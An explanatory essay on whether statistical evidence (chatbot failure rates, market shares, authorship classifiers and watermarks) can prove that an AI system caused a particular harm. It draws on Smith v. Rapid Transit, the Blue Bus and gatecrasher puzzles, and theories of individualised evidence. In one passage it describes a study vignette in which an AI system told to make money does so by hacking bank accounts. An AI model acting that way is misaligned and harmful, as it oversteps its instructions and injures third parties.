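# Can statistical evidence about an AI system's behaviour prove that it caused a particular harm?

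## What has to be proved, and what kinds of evidence there are

In most legal systems, a person seeking compensation for an injury must prove that the defendant caused it. When an AI system was involved, the best evidence often describes how such systems usually behave: how often a model fails in tests, how many incidents users have reported, or how much more common an injury is among users than among other people. This statistical behavioural evidence describes a whole class of events rather than the single event at issue in the lawsuit.

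Take an invented case. A company tests its chatbot on 1,000 conversations about medicines, and in 20 of them, or 2%, the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Later a user consults the chatbot about a painkiller, takes far too much of it and lands in hospital with poisoning. The user sues. The complaint is that the company left out a dosage check, a piece of software that would have compared every recommended dose with a standard table. To win on causation, the user needs three links:

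1. The output link: this chatbot gave this user a dangerous dose.
2. The feature link: the missing dosage check made the chatbot give it.
3. The harm link: without that answer, the user would have escaped the poisoning.

On its own, the 2% figure is evidence only about the feature link, and it is weak evidence. It can't show whether the user got the dose from this chatbot, a rival's chatbot or a forum post. It also can't help establish the harm link, because nobody in the company's test took any tablets, and the real user may have taken them before asking. The figure does show that the chatbot is prone to this error, so a dangerous answer can be explained without something unusual such as tampering. But it doesn't show how much the missing check contributed. To find that out, someone has to repeat the 1,000 conversations with the check in place. If the number of failures drops only from 20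 to 19, the missing check explains almost none of them, but if it drops to one, the missing check explains nearly all of them.

To argue from the 2% failure rate to the output link, the user also needs to know how often people who are told a dangerous dose are poisoned, and how often other users overdose for other reasons. The company measured neither. The 2% is a base rate, which is how common something is in a population before anything is known about the individual case. On its own it favours the company, because 98 conversations in 100 contain no dangerous dose. The poisoning shifts the odds, but how far depends on the two missing numbers. Suppose a million people consult the chatbot and 20,000 are told a dangerous dose. If one in 20 of those is poisoned, and one in 10,000 of the remaining 980,000 overdoses for some other reason, there are 1,000 poisonings in the first group and 98 in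 the second, so about 91% of the poisoned users had received a dangerous answer. If instead most people check the packet, and only one in 1,000 of those told a dangerous dose is poisoned, the counts are 20 and 98, and the share falls to 17% even though the failure rate is still 2%.

Choosing the population is also a problem, because the same event belongs to many groups with different failure rates. The group from which someone takes a rate is called a reference class. The chatbot might fail in 0.3% of conversations about common painkillers and in 9% of long conversations with misspelt drug names. A long conversation about a common painkiller whose name the user misspelt belongs to both groups, and both rates are accurate.

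### What causation is, and what proves it

Lawyers distinguish between general and specific causation in injury cases. General causation means that an exposure or a system can cause a type of harm, such as poisoning from a chatbot's wrong dosing advice. Specific causation means that the exposure or system caused this particular person's harm.

Courts usually judge the specific claim by the but-for test: A caused B if B would not have happened without A. California and some other places use a substantial-factor test, under which the conduct must have contributed more than trivially to the harm. The two tests mostly give the same answer, but they can differ when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. If the user had read the same wrong dose on a website that morning and would have followed either source, the chatbot's answer fails the but-for test but may still be a substantial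 factor. A jury used this wording in March 2026, when it found that negligence in the design and operation of Instagram and YouTube was a substantial factor in a plaintiff's harm (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). Courts also require proximate cause, which rules out liability for results that a reasonable person could not have foreseen.

All of these define what the user has to prove. The standard of proof sets how sure the court must be. The usual civil standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not or, as a number, a probability just over one half. The criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, is much higher, and courts generally decline to put a number on it.

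People often confuse the two questions. In a civil case, a court that is 60% sure the chatbot caused the poisoning finds that the chatbot caused it, not that the chatbot was 60% of the cause. The chatbot may also have caused a poisoning that nobody will ever be able to prove it caused, because the only record of the conversation is gone.

People can also disagree about causes even when they know all the relevant facts. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants short stories that stated what each party had done. In one, a user told an AI system to make money, and the system did so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated the system at 80 out of 100 as a cause of the losses and the user at 42. In another version, the user ordered the hacking, and the ranking reversed, with the user at 82 and the system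 at 62. Yet in that version, participants' estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the user did not differ measurably from their estimates without the system. So people use more than the but-for test to pick out "the" cause among several. Carro and Lagnado think perceived autonomy plays a part.

### Test results, logs and reruns

Test results are counts of how a system behaved when given a set of inputs. They are subject to sampling error. For example, 20 failures in 1,000 conversations are consistent with a true rate from about 1.3% to 3.1%, at 95% confidence. A larger test narrows that range, but it doesn't address the more serious concern that testers may ask different questions from real users or may have tested a different version of the model. Other statistical evidence about behaviour is of the same general kind. It includes market shares, which were at issue in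 *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, where the plaintiff had seen the bus that forced her off the road but could not establish which company it belonged to. It also includes risk ratios, which were routinely used in the litigation over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin.

A log is a record, made at the time, of what a system received, produced and did. It is the plainest example of individualised evidence, which bears on this particular event and not only on the class it belongs to (lawyers and philosophers dispute what else qualifies). A complete log of the user's conversation would settle the output link, and a later message such as "I took twelve" would help prove the harm link. Whether a log exists depends heavily on how the developer released the model. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares models that users reach through a company's own interface,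 where the company can record their use, with models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download and run. After a cyberattack with a downloaded model, the victims will often struggle to show which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation therefore has a perverse effect, because it gives developers a reason to choose the riskier form of release.

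In a counterfactual rerun, an investigator runs the system again from a recorded state with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes. Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, notes that somebody must have kept a snapshot of the model as it stood at the time, so that an expert can vary the inputs and observe the effect. In the poisoning case, the expert might run the user's own conversation 1,000 times without the dosage check and 1,000 times with it. If the dangerous dose appeared 400 times without the check and three times with it, the evidence for the feature link would look strong. This evidence would still consist of two rates, but for this conversation rather than for medicine questions in general. The reruns would add no evidence about the harm link, because they cannot repeat what happened to the user.

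Courts that deal with toxic substances already combine evidence in roughly this way. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), part of a manual for American judges, describes three disciplines that bear on factual causation. Exposure scientists estimate how much of a substance entered the body, toxicologists run controlled experiments on animals and cells to learn what a dose does, and epidemiologists compare how often groups of people fall ill. For an AI system, a log is roughly like exposure science, a rerun like toxicology, and a failure rate or a study of users like epidemiology. The AI evidence can be weaker in one respect, because the system may have changed between the injury and the trial, while a chemical's composition stays the same.

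### Why machine learning makes proof harder

If a conventional pharmacy program recommended a fatal dose, an expert could look for the line of code that held the wrong number. A machine-learning system has no such line, because its behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers working together in a mathematical model that its developers fit to example data. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) names four features of such systems that make causation hard to prove: they learn statistical associations, not causes, so they can fail when conditions change; their workings are opaque; their behaviour in new situations is hard to predict; and some keep learning after release. The paper works through cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools, and deliberately assumes a cooperative defendant who hands over documentation,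 training data and logs. It concludes that even then, an expert could have great difficulty proving fault or defect.

A chatbot's language model normally produces text by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of weighted options, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next. A single rerun that gives a safe dose therefore doesn't disprove an earlier dangerous answer. The randomness also makes the but-for test a little awkward to apply, because the best answer to "Would the chatbot have given a safe answer if the check had been there?" may be "in 997 runs out of 1,000".

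Anyone examining an AI system must also decide which version to examine, because developers revise their models and retire old ones, often long before a case comes to trial. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the same judges' manual, Baker and Hobart (2025) warn that for many applications the algorithm in use today will differ from tomorrow's. They give the example of Google's search engine, which by some accounts the company adjusts 500 to 600 times a year.

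Finally, the developer holds most of the records and has mixed incentives to create them. A company that investigates its product's risks can later point to its diligence, but Ramakrishnan notes that it also creates potential evidence of causation and of its own knowledge, which can expose it to punitive damages. The company in the invented example was unusual in measuring its 2% figure.

### Does opacity defeat the causation tests?

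Bathaee drew the drastic conclusion that the law's tests for intent and causation fail when applied to black-box systems, because those systems are opaque. The tests developed around human conduct. Lawyers can cross-examine a person and read the emails and memos they leave, but can get nothing comparable from a neural network. Bathaee distinguished weak black boxes, whose inputs an expert can roughly rank by importance, from strong ones, for which even a rough ranking is impossible.

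The argument about proximate cause is that if even the creator of a system cannot foresee what it will do, a reasonable person cannot either, and the foreseeability test becomes an arbitrary cutoff. The argument also covers tests that require a connection between the wrong and the injury, such as reliance in fraud cases. Bathaee imagines an investment fund whose AI buys shares in a company that has lied about a research project. The fund has to prove reliance on the lie. If the AI is a strong black box, the fund cannot tell whether the false information carried any weight in the AI's decision. If it is a weak one, the fund still has to show that the information was decisive, and it needs the snapshot to do so.

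Neither half is a direct objection to the but-for test, though the investment example comes close, because the fund's problem is much like the feature link in the poisoning case. The half about foreseeability seems to use the wrong measure. A company that has found dangerous doses in 2% of its tests knows that its chatbot gives them, even if it cannot predict when or explain why. The treatise that Bathaee cites for the foreseeability test defines it by the kind of harm a defendant could foresee, and poisoning is the kind of harm to expect from dangerous doses. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, makes the related argument that excusing a developer because the causal pathway was novel, complex or obscure puts the responsibility in the wrong place. A failure rate can therefore help considerably to prove foreseeability even when it does little to prove specific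 causation.

A growing number of scholars have doubts like Bathaee's, according to Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025). They question whether legal frameworks built for human agency and deterministic causation can cope with AI. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), by contrast, observes that AI has yet to displace the traditional doctrines of tort, the law of civil wrongs. Abraham and Sharkey go further in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), arguing that courts can overcome most black-box obstacles with conventional principles or small adjustments to them, because the main standards are objective. A court can ask whether the company behaved reasonably, or whether the design was defective, without knowing anything about the system's "decision-making". Kenneth Abraham's view has changed somewhat since 2019, when he and Robert Rabin argued that highly automated vehicles would put "overwhelming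 stress on the premises" of traditional tort analysis.

Ramakrishnan gives the same reply with more familiar examples. Courts decide cases about human error without first explaining how the brain works, and in car-design cases they look at the manufacturer's policies, its release decisions and the overall fatality rates of the model line.

That is a good answer on fault but a less complete one on causation, because a court may find that the company behaved unreasonably and still not know whether reasonable conduct would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan concedes that this worry has more force, and considers the law professor Gabriel Weil's version of it. Suppose a developer negligently skips some safety testing and its model then gives a user harmful advice. The user must show that more testing would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have held the model back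 or added safeguards. Since nobody can trace the path through the model from the missing test to the bad advice, Weil would hold developers strictly liable, without requiring proof of negligence.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the proof of causation when the ordinary rules would shut out a whole category of deserving plaintiffs. They often do so because the defendant was negligent, as in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), where a patient was prescribed twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain type of accident, and that type of accident then happens, a court or jury may find that the negligence caused it. By the same reasoning, evidence that leaving out the dosage check makes dangerous doses more likely could go far toward proving causation for the poisoned user. But everyone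 in *Zuchowicz* knew where the prescription had come from, and a user who cannot show which chatbot gave the answer cannot identify a negligent act.

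## Smith v. Rapid Transit: can a market share identify the wrongdoer?

At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came toward her at about forty miles an hour. She turned to the right to avoid it and hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued the Rapid Transit company, which accepted that if it owned the bus and its employee was driving, a jury could decide whether the driver had been negligent. The remaining question was whose bus it was, which corresponds to the output link in the chatbot example.

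Smith's evidence that the bus belonged to Rapid Transit was circumstantial but fairly good. Rapid Transit had the only licence to run a bus line on Main Street, and the other line in Winthrop used different streets. According to the company's timetable, a bus left Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a half-hour trip that included Main Street, so it should have been about halfway along at one o'clock. The direction also fits, since Smith was driving toward the Highlands and the bus was coming the other way.

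The trial judge nevertheless directed a verdict for the company, taking the decision away from the jury, and the state's highest court agreed. Justice Spalding wrote in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc.* (1945) that private or chartered buses could also use the street. At most, "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" the claim that the bus was Rapid Transit's, and that was not enough. He used a comparison from an earlier case. If coloured cars outnumber black ones among this year's models, a court still can't conclude from this that an undescribed car of this year is coloured. Proof requires whoever decides the case to hold an "actual belief" derived from the evidence.

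"Somewhat" looks like an understatement. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft book chapter about the case, points out that nobody claimed the chance that the bus was private or chartered was anywhere near 50%.

### The Blue Bus puzzle

The classroom version of *Smith* adds a percentage that the court was never given. In Laurence Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), a blue bus negligently runs someone down, and the victim can prove only that the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. Later writers have changed the colours and percentages, and this section uses 75%.

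In one hypothetical trial, the Blue and Red companies have equal fleets, and a witness says the bus that caused the injury was blue. Tests show that the witness correctly identifies a bus's colour at night 75% of the time, whichever colour it is. In a second trial there is no witness, but Blue runs 75% of the buses. Without other evidence, the probability that Blue's bus caused the injury is 75% in both trials. Yet most people would accept a verdict against Blue based on the witness's testimony and feel uneasy about one based on fleet sizes. Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, observes that this difference seems to persist even when the two kinds of evidence make Blue's responsibility equally likely. Psychologists have found the same reluctance in experiments and call it the Wells effect.

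Eyewitness testimony is often worse evidence than statistics. Suppose Blue runs only 10% of the buses and the same witness says the bus was blue. In 1,000 such accidents, the witness would correctly call 75 of the 100 blue buses blue, but would also call 225 of the 900 red buses blue, so only a quarter of the "blue" reports would be right. A jury that heard the witness and never learned the fleet sizes could easily find against Blue even though Blue was probably not responsible.

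### The case for following the share

Legal probabilists hold that a standard of proof is a probability threshold, and that a court should find for the side whose case the evidence puts above that threshold. On this view, the plaintiff should win the Blue Bus case because a 75% probability meets the civil standard of "more likely than not", whether it comes from a witness or a fleet register.

The argument from errors is stronger than the argument from definitions. Suppose that in 100 accidents the victim's only evidence is Blue's 75% share. Courts would be wrong about 25 times if they always found against Blue, and about 75 times if they always ruled against the victim. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, concludes that anyone who worries about unjust verdicts and has no preference for either side should want the plaintiff to win. Even Tribe, who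 defends the result in *Smith*, concedes that the decision would make no sense as a way to keep errors down if the court meant that plaintiffs need some extra margin of probability above one half.

People who feel that a verdict against Blue would be unfair tend to picture an innocent bus company. In *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, Schmalbeck (1986) points out that the victim is innocent too, and bears the whole loss if the claim fails. The two possible injustices are about the same size, but wrongly rejecting the victim's claim is more probable than wrongly holding Blue liable.

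Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, adds that a rule against bare statistics decides a whole class of cases for the defendant in advance. For example, some workers breathed asbestos dust under several negligent employers and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer that a single fibre could cause, according to a medical theory popular at the time. No worker could show which employer's fibre had caused the cancer, so every claim failed under the ordinary rule. Courts made exceptions in a line of cases that began with *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*.

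### Three objections and how far they go

Tribe argues that if market share is enough to prove liability, the company that owns four-fifths of the blue buses will pay for all of the unexplained accidents, however carefully its drivers behave. Its smaller rival will pay for none, and so has less reason to train its drivers. Schmalbeck replies that hit-and-run accidents by unidentified taxis or buses are too rare for this to matter much, and that courts can divide the damages by market share where the pattern does recur, as with drugs from several makers. Rejecting market share as proof also distorts incentives, because then neither company pays for any unexplained accident. But Schmalbeck's point about rarity would not hold for AI. The company behind the leading chatbot might face the same kind of claim thousands of times, whenever a harmful text of unknown origin turned up, and in an all-or-nothing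 system it would lose every claim if its market share passed one half.

Another objection is that a sensible juror may wonder why a plaintiff has offered only a percentage by the end of a long trial. Tribe thinks this suspicion can rationally lower the probability that the defendant's bus was responsible to below one half, even if the defendant owns 99% of the buses. A court may also want to penalise the omission so that future plaintiffs look harder for evidence. But Tribe accepts that the statistics alone might be enough if the plaintiff has a good explanation for the gap. The objection therefore applies to plaintiffs who don't explain the gap, and leaves open what a market share can prove when no better evidence exists. Schmalbeck points out that defendants can investigate too, and that if courts demand more from plaintiffs, defendants can do less. In *Smith* the obvious person to ask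 was whoever drove the 12:45 bus, but the opinion mentions no testimony from any driver.

The hardest objection to answer is that the probability depends on which market share is used. Blue may own 75% of the buses in town, 40% of those on this street and 90% of those running after midnight. Schmalbeck, who would let the plaintiff win on a 60% share, treats doubt about the figure as the real source of the unease. A quality inspector who finds three faulty light bulbs in a box of 50 and one who finds 60 in a random sample of 1,000 would both estimate a 6% fault rate, but the first has much less reason to trust the estimate. A taxi company's share of the fleet is like the small sample, because its cabs might mostly do airport runs or its drivers might have unusually clean records. If the plaintiff checked accident rates, traffic tickets and routes, and all of them also came out at 60%, the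 estimate would stay the same, but a juror could rely on it with much more confidence.

A market share can even point to the wrong company. *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference*, an undated draft paper, gives an example with 80 blue buses and 20 red ones. Exactly one of the two companies has a reckless policy that gives each of its buses a 5% chance of crashing, either company is equally likely to be the reckless one, and exactly one bus crashes. If Blue were reckless, the expected number of crashes would be about four and the chance of exactly one would be only 7%, whereas if Red were reckless, the expected number would be one and the chance of exactly one would be 38%. So the probability that Blue is responsible is about 16%, although it owns 80% of the buses. If the policy raises the risk to only 1% per bus, that probability rises to roughly two-thirds.

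This seriously weakens the classroom example, because "80% of the buses" becomes "80% likely" only if every bus was equally likely to be the one that crashed. A share might still support a verdict when that condition is met. In the taxi version of the case, for instance, the plaintiff might have good evidence that cabs from both companies were equally likely to crash on that road that night. Many people would still feel uneasy about the verdict, and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson tried to explain why.

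### Thomson's answer: evidence needs a causal connection

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines a town with two taxi companies, Red Cab and Green Cab. A weaving cab forces Mrs. Smith into a parked car. She couldn't see its colour, but six in ten of the cabs out that night belonged to Red Cab. Thomson accepts that there is a 60% probability that the cab was Red Cab's, and that individualised evidence need not make the probability any higher. Her objection is that Red Cab's share of the cabs has no causal connection to the fact Mrs. Smith has to prove, which is that one of its cabs caused the accident.

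That connection can run in several directions:

- A witness says the cab looked red. If the cab was red, its colour explains why it looked red to the witness, so the evidence is an effect of the fact.
- Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, and it turned into a drunken brawl. The party would help explain why a Red Cab driver caused the crash, so the evidence is a cause of the fact.
- A red cab hit another parked car four blocks further on, and its driver seemed drunk. The drunkenness would explain both crashes, so the evidence and the fact share a cause.

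Red Cab's ownership of six cabs in ten neither caused any part of the accident nor resulted from it.

Thomson's distinction depends on whether the evidence has a causal connection to the alleged wrong, not on whether it is statistical. The evidence in the real *Smith* case contained no statistics, and Thomson suggests that the court found a causal connection lacking. Statistical evidence can have such a connection. If a company's workforce differs sharply in racial make-up from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant. In the case of the poisoned chatbot user, the chatbot's market share would not qualify as individualised evidence, but a 2% failure rate in tests of the same chatbot might, because the missing dosage check would explain both the failures in the tests and the dangerous answer to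 the user.

Thomson uses a lottery to explain why a court should care about the causal connection even if it adds nothing to the probability. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets, concludes that Bert will lose, and turns out to be right. Alfred still didn't know that Bert would lose, because the belief was true only by luck. If Alfred had told Bert "I know you will lose", and Bert had thrown the tickets away, Bert could fairly complain even after losing. When jurors find a defendant liable, others act on the verdict and make the defendant pay. So on this view jurors need something that would guarantee that the verdict is true, as the cab's redness does if it caused the witness to say "red". In a civil case they need only think it more likely than not that they have such a guarantee, so a witness who is right 70% of the time can be enough.

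The main criticism is that "luck" and "guarantee" may be other names for probability. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Thomson, 'Liability and Individualized Evidence'* (2012), a set of course notes in the philosophy of law, compares a witness who is 70% reliable with a company that owns 70% of the cabs. If the court finds against Red Cab in both cases and is right both times, it is unclear why only one of those findings would be a matter of luck. Neither case has a guarantee if that means a probability close to one, and any other meaning needs to be explained.

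Thomson's partial answer is that when a witness is right in the ordinary way, the cab's colour causes the testimony and so the verdict, whereas it plays no part in a correct verdict based on market share. This difference is real and doesn't depend on how high the probability is, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. If either kind of evidence makes Red Cab 70% likely to be responsible, three in ten verdicts against the company will be wrong. The causal account also has an awkward jump just below 100%. If Red Cab owned every cab in town, testimony that the vehicle was a cab would be enough to identify Red Cab. If Green Cab then bought a single cab, reducing Red Cab's share to 99.9%, the same testimony would no longer be individualised evidence against Red Cab. Thomson's account seems better at describing where courts draw the line than at justifying it. Other philosophers propose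 different tests, such as whether a belief in liability would have changed if the defendant had been innocent (sensitivity), or whether an error would need some explanation (normic support).

### Which model wrote this?

Suppose the poisoned user kept only a copy of the dangerous answer, pasted into a notes app without the chatbot's name. Any of five or six companies' chatbots could have produced it. The defendant's chatbot handles 20% of the questions people ask chatbots about medicines, so before anyone looks at the text, the odds that it came from this chatbot are 1 to 4. Even a legal probabilist would dismiss the claim on that evidence. Choosing which population to use for the market share is also at least as difficult as it was for the buses. A company might have 20% of all users but a much smaller share of dangerous answers, because its chatbot usually declines to name a dose.

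The text itself may show where it came from. Some developers add a watermark, which in text is usually a statistical pattern. The software picks certain words slightly more often, according to a secret key, and anyone with the key can test for the pattern. Generated images can also carry watermarks in their pixels. If a text has no watermark, an expert can use a stylistic classifier, a program trained on many samples to tell models apart by their wording.

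The strength of a trace depends on how much more often it appears when the suspected model is the source than when another one is. This figure is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a classifier attributes a text to the defendant's model in 80% of cases where that model wrote it, and in 4% of cases where another model did. The ratio is 20. To combine it with the market share, multiply the odds:

odds after the trace = odds before the trace × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 20 = 5

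Odds of 5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 83%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such texts, the defendant's model wrote 200, and the classifier correctly attributes 160 of them to it. Other models wrote the remaining 800, and the classifier wrongly attributes 32 of those to the defendant's model. So 160 of the 192 attributions are right.

On Thomson's account, the trace is individualised evidence, like the testimony of the witness who saw a red cab, because if the model wrote the text, that would explain the pattern in it. But the probability still depends on market share. If the defendant had 2% of the market instead of 20%, the odds would start at 1 to 49, and the same trace would raise the probability only to 29%. A court that admitted the classifier's result but refused to hear about market share could not tell a strong case from a weak one. Tribe allows for this combination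 in principle, since mathematical evidence that proves little alone can be useful alongside other evidence. But much of his article is about how hard it is to combine the two fairly in front of a jury.

Real classifiers can be considerably more accurate than the invented one. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a program to identify whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. On texts it had not seen before, it was right 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The differences lay largely in the choice of words, and they persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text. If the errors are spread evenly across the four wrong answers, the likelihood ratio is about 134, which would raise a 2% probability based on market share to about 73%.

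The classifier would be less reliable in court than in that test, where it had to pick one of five models and one of the five was always the right answer. In a real dispute, the text might come from a model outside the five, much as Spalding pointed out that the bus might have been chartered. Suppose the defendant's model produces 20% of the texts, the other four produce 50%, and models outside the test produce 30%. If the classifier attributes a fifth of the outside models' texts to the defendant's model, the probability that the defendant's model wrote a matched text falls from 97% to 75%. Some developers train new models on the output of older ones. If many of the outside models were trained on the output of the defendant's model, the classifier might attribute half of their texts to it, and the probability would fall to 56%. An expert would also have to train the classifier on the version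 of the model in use at the time, and on answers of the same kind and length as the one in dispute.

Someone may also have forged the trace. Thomson remarks that a witness's report of seeing a cab is weaker evidence when more vehicles on the road are disguised as cabs. A watermark is likewise weaker evidence if outsiders have learned to copy it. If users can remove the watermark by rewording the text, its absence is only weak evidence that the system didn't write the text.

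A correct match identifies the model but may not identify the right defendant. If anyone can download and run the model, a match is like knowing who made the bus but not who was driving it. If a chatbot runs only on its developer's own computers, searching the developer's logs for the exact wording of the answer is a better test than any classifier. Finding the text in the user's conversation proves the output link. If the logs are complete and don't contain the text, the user has probably sued the wrong company. A developer that could run this search but declines to is poorly placed to object that the user's evidence is merely statistical.

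## The gatecrasher: what is missing from a bare statistic?

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo organiser who counts 1,000 people in the seats but has taken money from only 499. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can say who paid and who climbed over the fence. The organiser sues one spectator, A, for the price of admission. The only evidence is that 501 of the 1,000 people present didn't pay, which makes it 50.1% probable that A didn't, just over the civil standard of proof. Cohen thought it "manifestly unjust" that A should lose.

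If an argument is enough to hold A liable, it is enough to hold every other spectator liable too. The organiser could then collect 1,000 judgments on top of the 499 admissions, making 1,499 payments for 1,000 seats. Courts would be wrong 499 times if they found against everyone and 501 times if they dismissed every claim, so following the statistic would prevent two errors in a thousand cases.

People resist the verdict even when nearly everyone cheated, so the narrow margin isn't the whole problem. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses the example of a stadium with 1,000 people and ten tickets sold, where any one spectator is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher. Thomson would say that the headcount has no causal connection to what that spectator did. Other philosophers have tried to explain what is missing using theories of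 knowledge and justified belief.

Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, argues that the puzzle rests on a mistake about how courts work. A plaintiff has to allege a particular act, but the 501 people who got into the rodeo free did so at 501 different moments. The chance that A made any particular one of those entries is one in 1,000. Schauer compares this to the case of a man who admits to one of a city's ten recent burglaries but won't say which. Most people agree that a court can't convict him without identifying the burglary.

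The comparison seems weak, because A came in only once. The organiser can identify that entry, and the only question is whether A paid for it. But the point matters for AI. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 2% of a million conversations, it has almost certainly given dangerous advice to thousands of people, but that doesn't help any one of them until that person can point to a conversation.

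### Sensitivity and incentives

In Thomson's lottery example, a ticket holder doesn't know that the ticket has lost just because the odds against it are a million to one. Someone in a smaller lottery who checks the numbers in a newspaper does know, even if the chance of a misprint makes this person just as likely to be wrong as the first ticket holder. Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by asking what would have happened if the ticket had won. The newspaper would probably have printed the winning number, and its reader would have stopped believing that the ticket had lost. The person who relied only on the odds would still have believed it. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false, so the newspaper reader's belief is sensitive and the other ticket holder's is not.

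A finding against a spectator at the stadium is insensitive, meaning that it would have been the same if he had bought a ticket. The organiser would then have sold eleven tickets instead of ten, and the probability that he hadn't paid would have been 98.9% instead of 99%. A video of him climbing the fence is better evidence, because there would probably be no such video if he had paid.

Cohen's numbers don't fit this account. If A had paid, 500 of the 1,000 spectators would have paid, the probability of non-payment would have been exactly one half, and the organiser would have lost. So the finding against A is sensitive, but only because the numbers are so close, and that doesn't seem to make it any fairer.

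Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children. In one system, courts convict only when they know the defendant is guilty. In the other, courts sometimes convict without knowledge but punish fewer innocent people. They argue that anyone who chose the first system would be making a fetish of knowledge.

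They want sensitive evidence because it gives people an incentive to obey the law, an argument they adapt from Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence about a defendant's character. John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98% of the crowd got in free and courts accept that figure as proof, he will lose in court whether he pays or not, so he may as well save his money. The law gives him a reason to pay only if he can truthfully say, "if I pay, they won't punish me". After the event, the same condition is expressed as "if he had paid, we would not have punished him", and a verdict is sensitive when this is true.

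Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, replies that few wrongs have this structure. John's choice makes no difference because hundreds of others will gatecrash anyway. But if a man decides not to attack a stranger on the way home, there will usually be no attack and no investigation, so he has good reason to hold back even if courts accept statistics. Enoch and Fisher later conceded that courts should admit statistical evidence in such cases, and Gardiner points out that these include most crimes and civil wrongs. The argument also seems to give the wrong kind of reason, because people who object to the verdict against A think that it wrongs A, however it affects future spectators' behaviour.

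Incentives work differently again when the statistic describes a company's own product. John can't change the proportion of gatecrashers, but a developer can lower its chatbot's failure rate by adding a dosage check, and has more reason to do so if courts count the rate against it. That would also give it more reason to stop measuring the rate, so the incentive argument doesn't clearly favour keeping failure rates out of court.

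Sensitivity also gives the wrong result in some cases. In *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, the philosopher Martin Smith imagines a witness who truthfully reports that a Blue bus caused an accident, but who has a grudge against the company and would have blamed it anyway. A finding based on this testimony is insensitive, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge does nothing wrong by relying on the testimony.

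In another of Smith's examples, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot, and the till shows that only one of them paid. Police stop Joe with one of the televisions. Joe is an opportunist who would not have been among the hundred if he hadn't stolen it, so the evidence against him is sensitive. But the evidence is still only that 99 of the 100 were thieves, and convicting him on it seems as wrong as before.

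Enoch and colleagues anticipate the objection about dishonest witnesses. They reply that good testimony is sensitive, whereas even good statistical evidence is not. Joe's case is a counterexample to their claim about statistical evidence. Smith also objects that a court could not apply the sensitivity test, because it would have to know whether Joe was guilty before it could tell whether the evidence was good enough to convict him. The evidence is sensitive if Joe stole the television, but not if he is the one who paid, because then the same evidence exists although he is innocent.

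### Normic support: would a mistake need explaining?

Smith's own test uses only the evidence in front of the court. Evidence normically supports a claim if it would be less normal, meaning it would need more explanation, for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. If a video shows Joe grabbing a television and running, but he is innocent, there must be some explanation, such as a lookalike or a doctored recording. If 99 of the 100 people stole their televisions and Joe happened to be the one who paid, his innocence needs no further explanation.

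Testimony from a witness with a secret grudge passes this test, because nothing in evidence gives a reason to doubt it. If the grudge comes out in cross-examination, the testimony may no longer provide normic support. Smith proposes normic support as a necessary condition for a verdict, and courts could apply it alongside a probability threshold.

DNA evidence is a problem for this proposal. In a "cold hit", police have no suspect until a profile from the crime scene matches one in a database. A laboratory error or a planted sample would need explaining, but a coincidence would not, since two people can share a profile by chance. A conviction on a cold hit alone therefore fails Smith's test, however unlikely the coincidence. Yet courts have accepted such evidence. Ross (2019), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, cites *Wilson v DPP* (2017), an Irish case in which a forensic scientist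 put the chance that an unrelated person would share the profile at one in a billion. The prosecution had no other evidence, and the judges held that such evidence could be sufficient.

People can easily mistake such a figure for the probability that the suspect is innocent, which also depends on how many people could have left the sample. Suppose 60 million people could have left it and one person in ten million has the profile. About six others will match by chance, so without further evidence the suspect is only about 14% likely to be the source. If one person in a billion has the profile, the probability is about 94%. In *R v Lashley* (2000), the court rejected a DNA case because five or six people in the United Kingdom might have fitted the profile. Some cold hits therefore fail simply because the probability is too low, and only hits on rarer profiles cast doubt on Smith's test.

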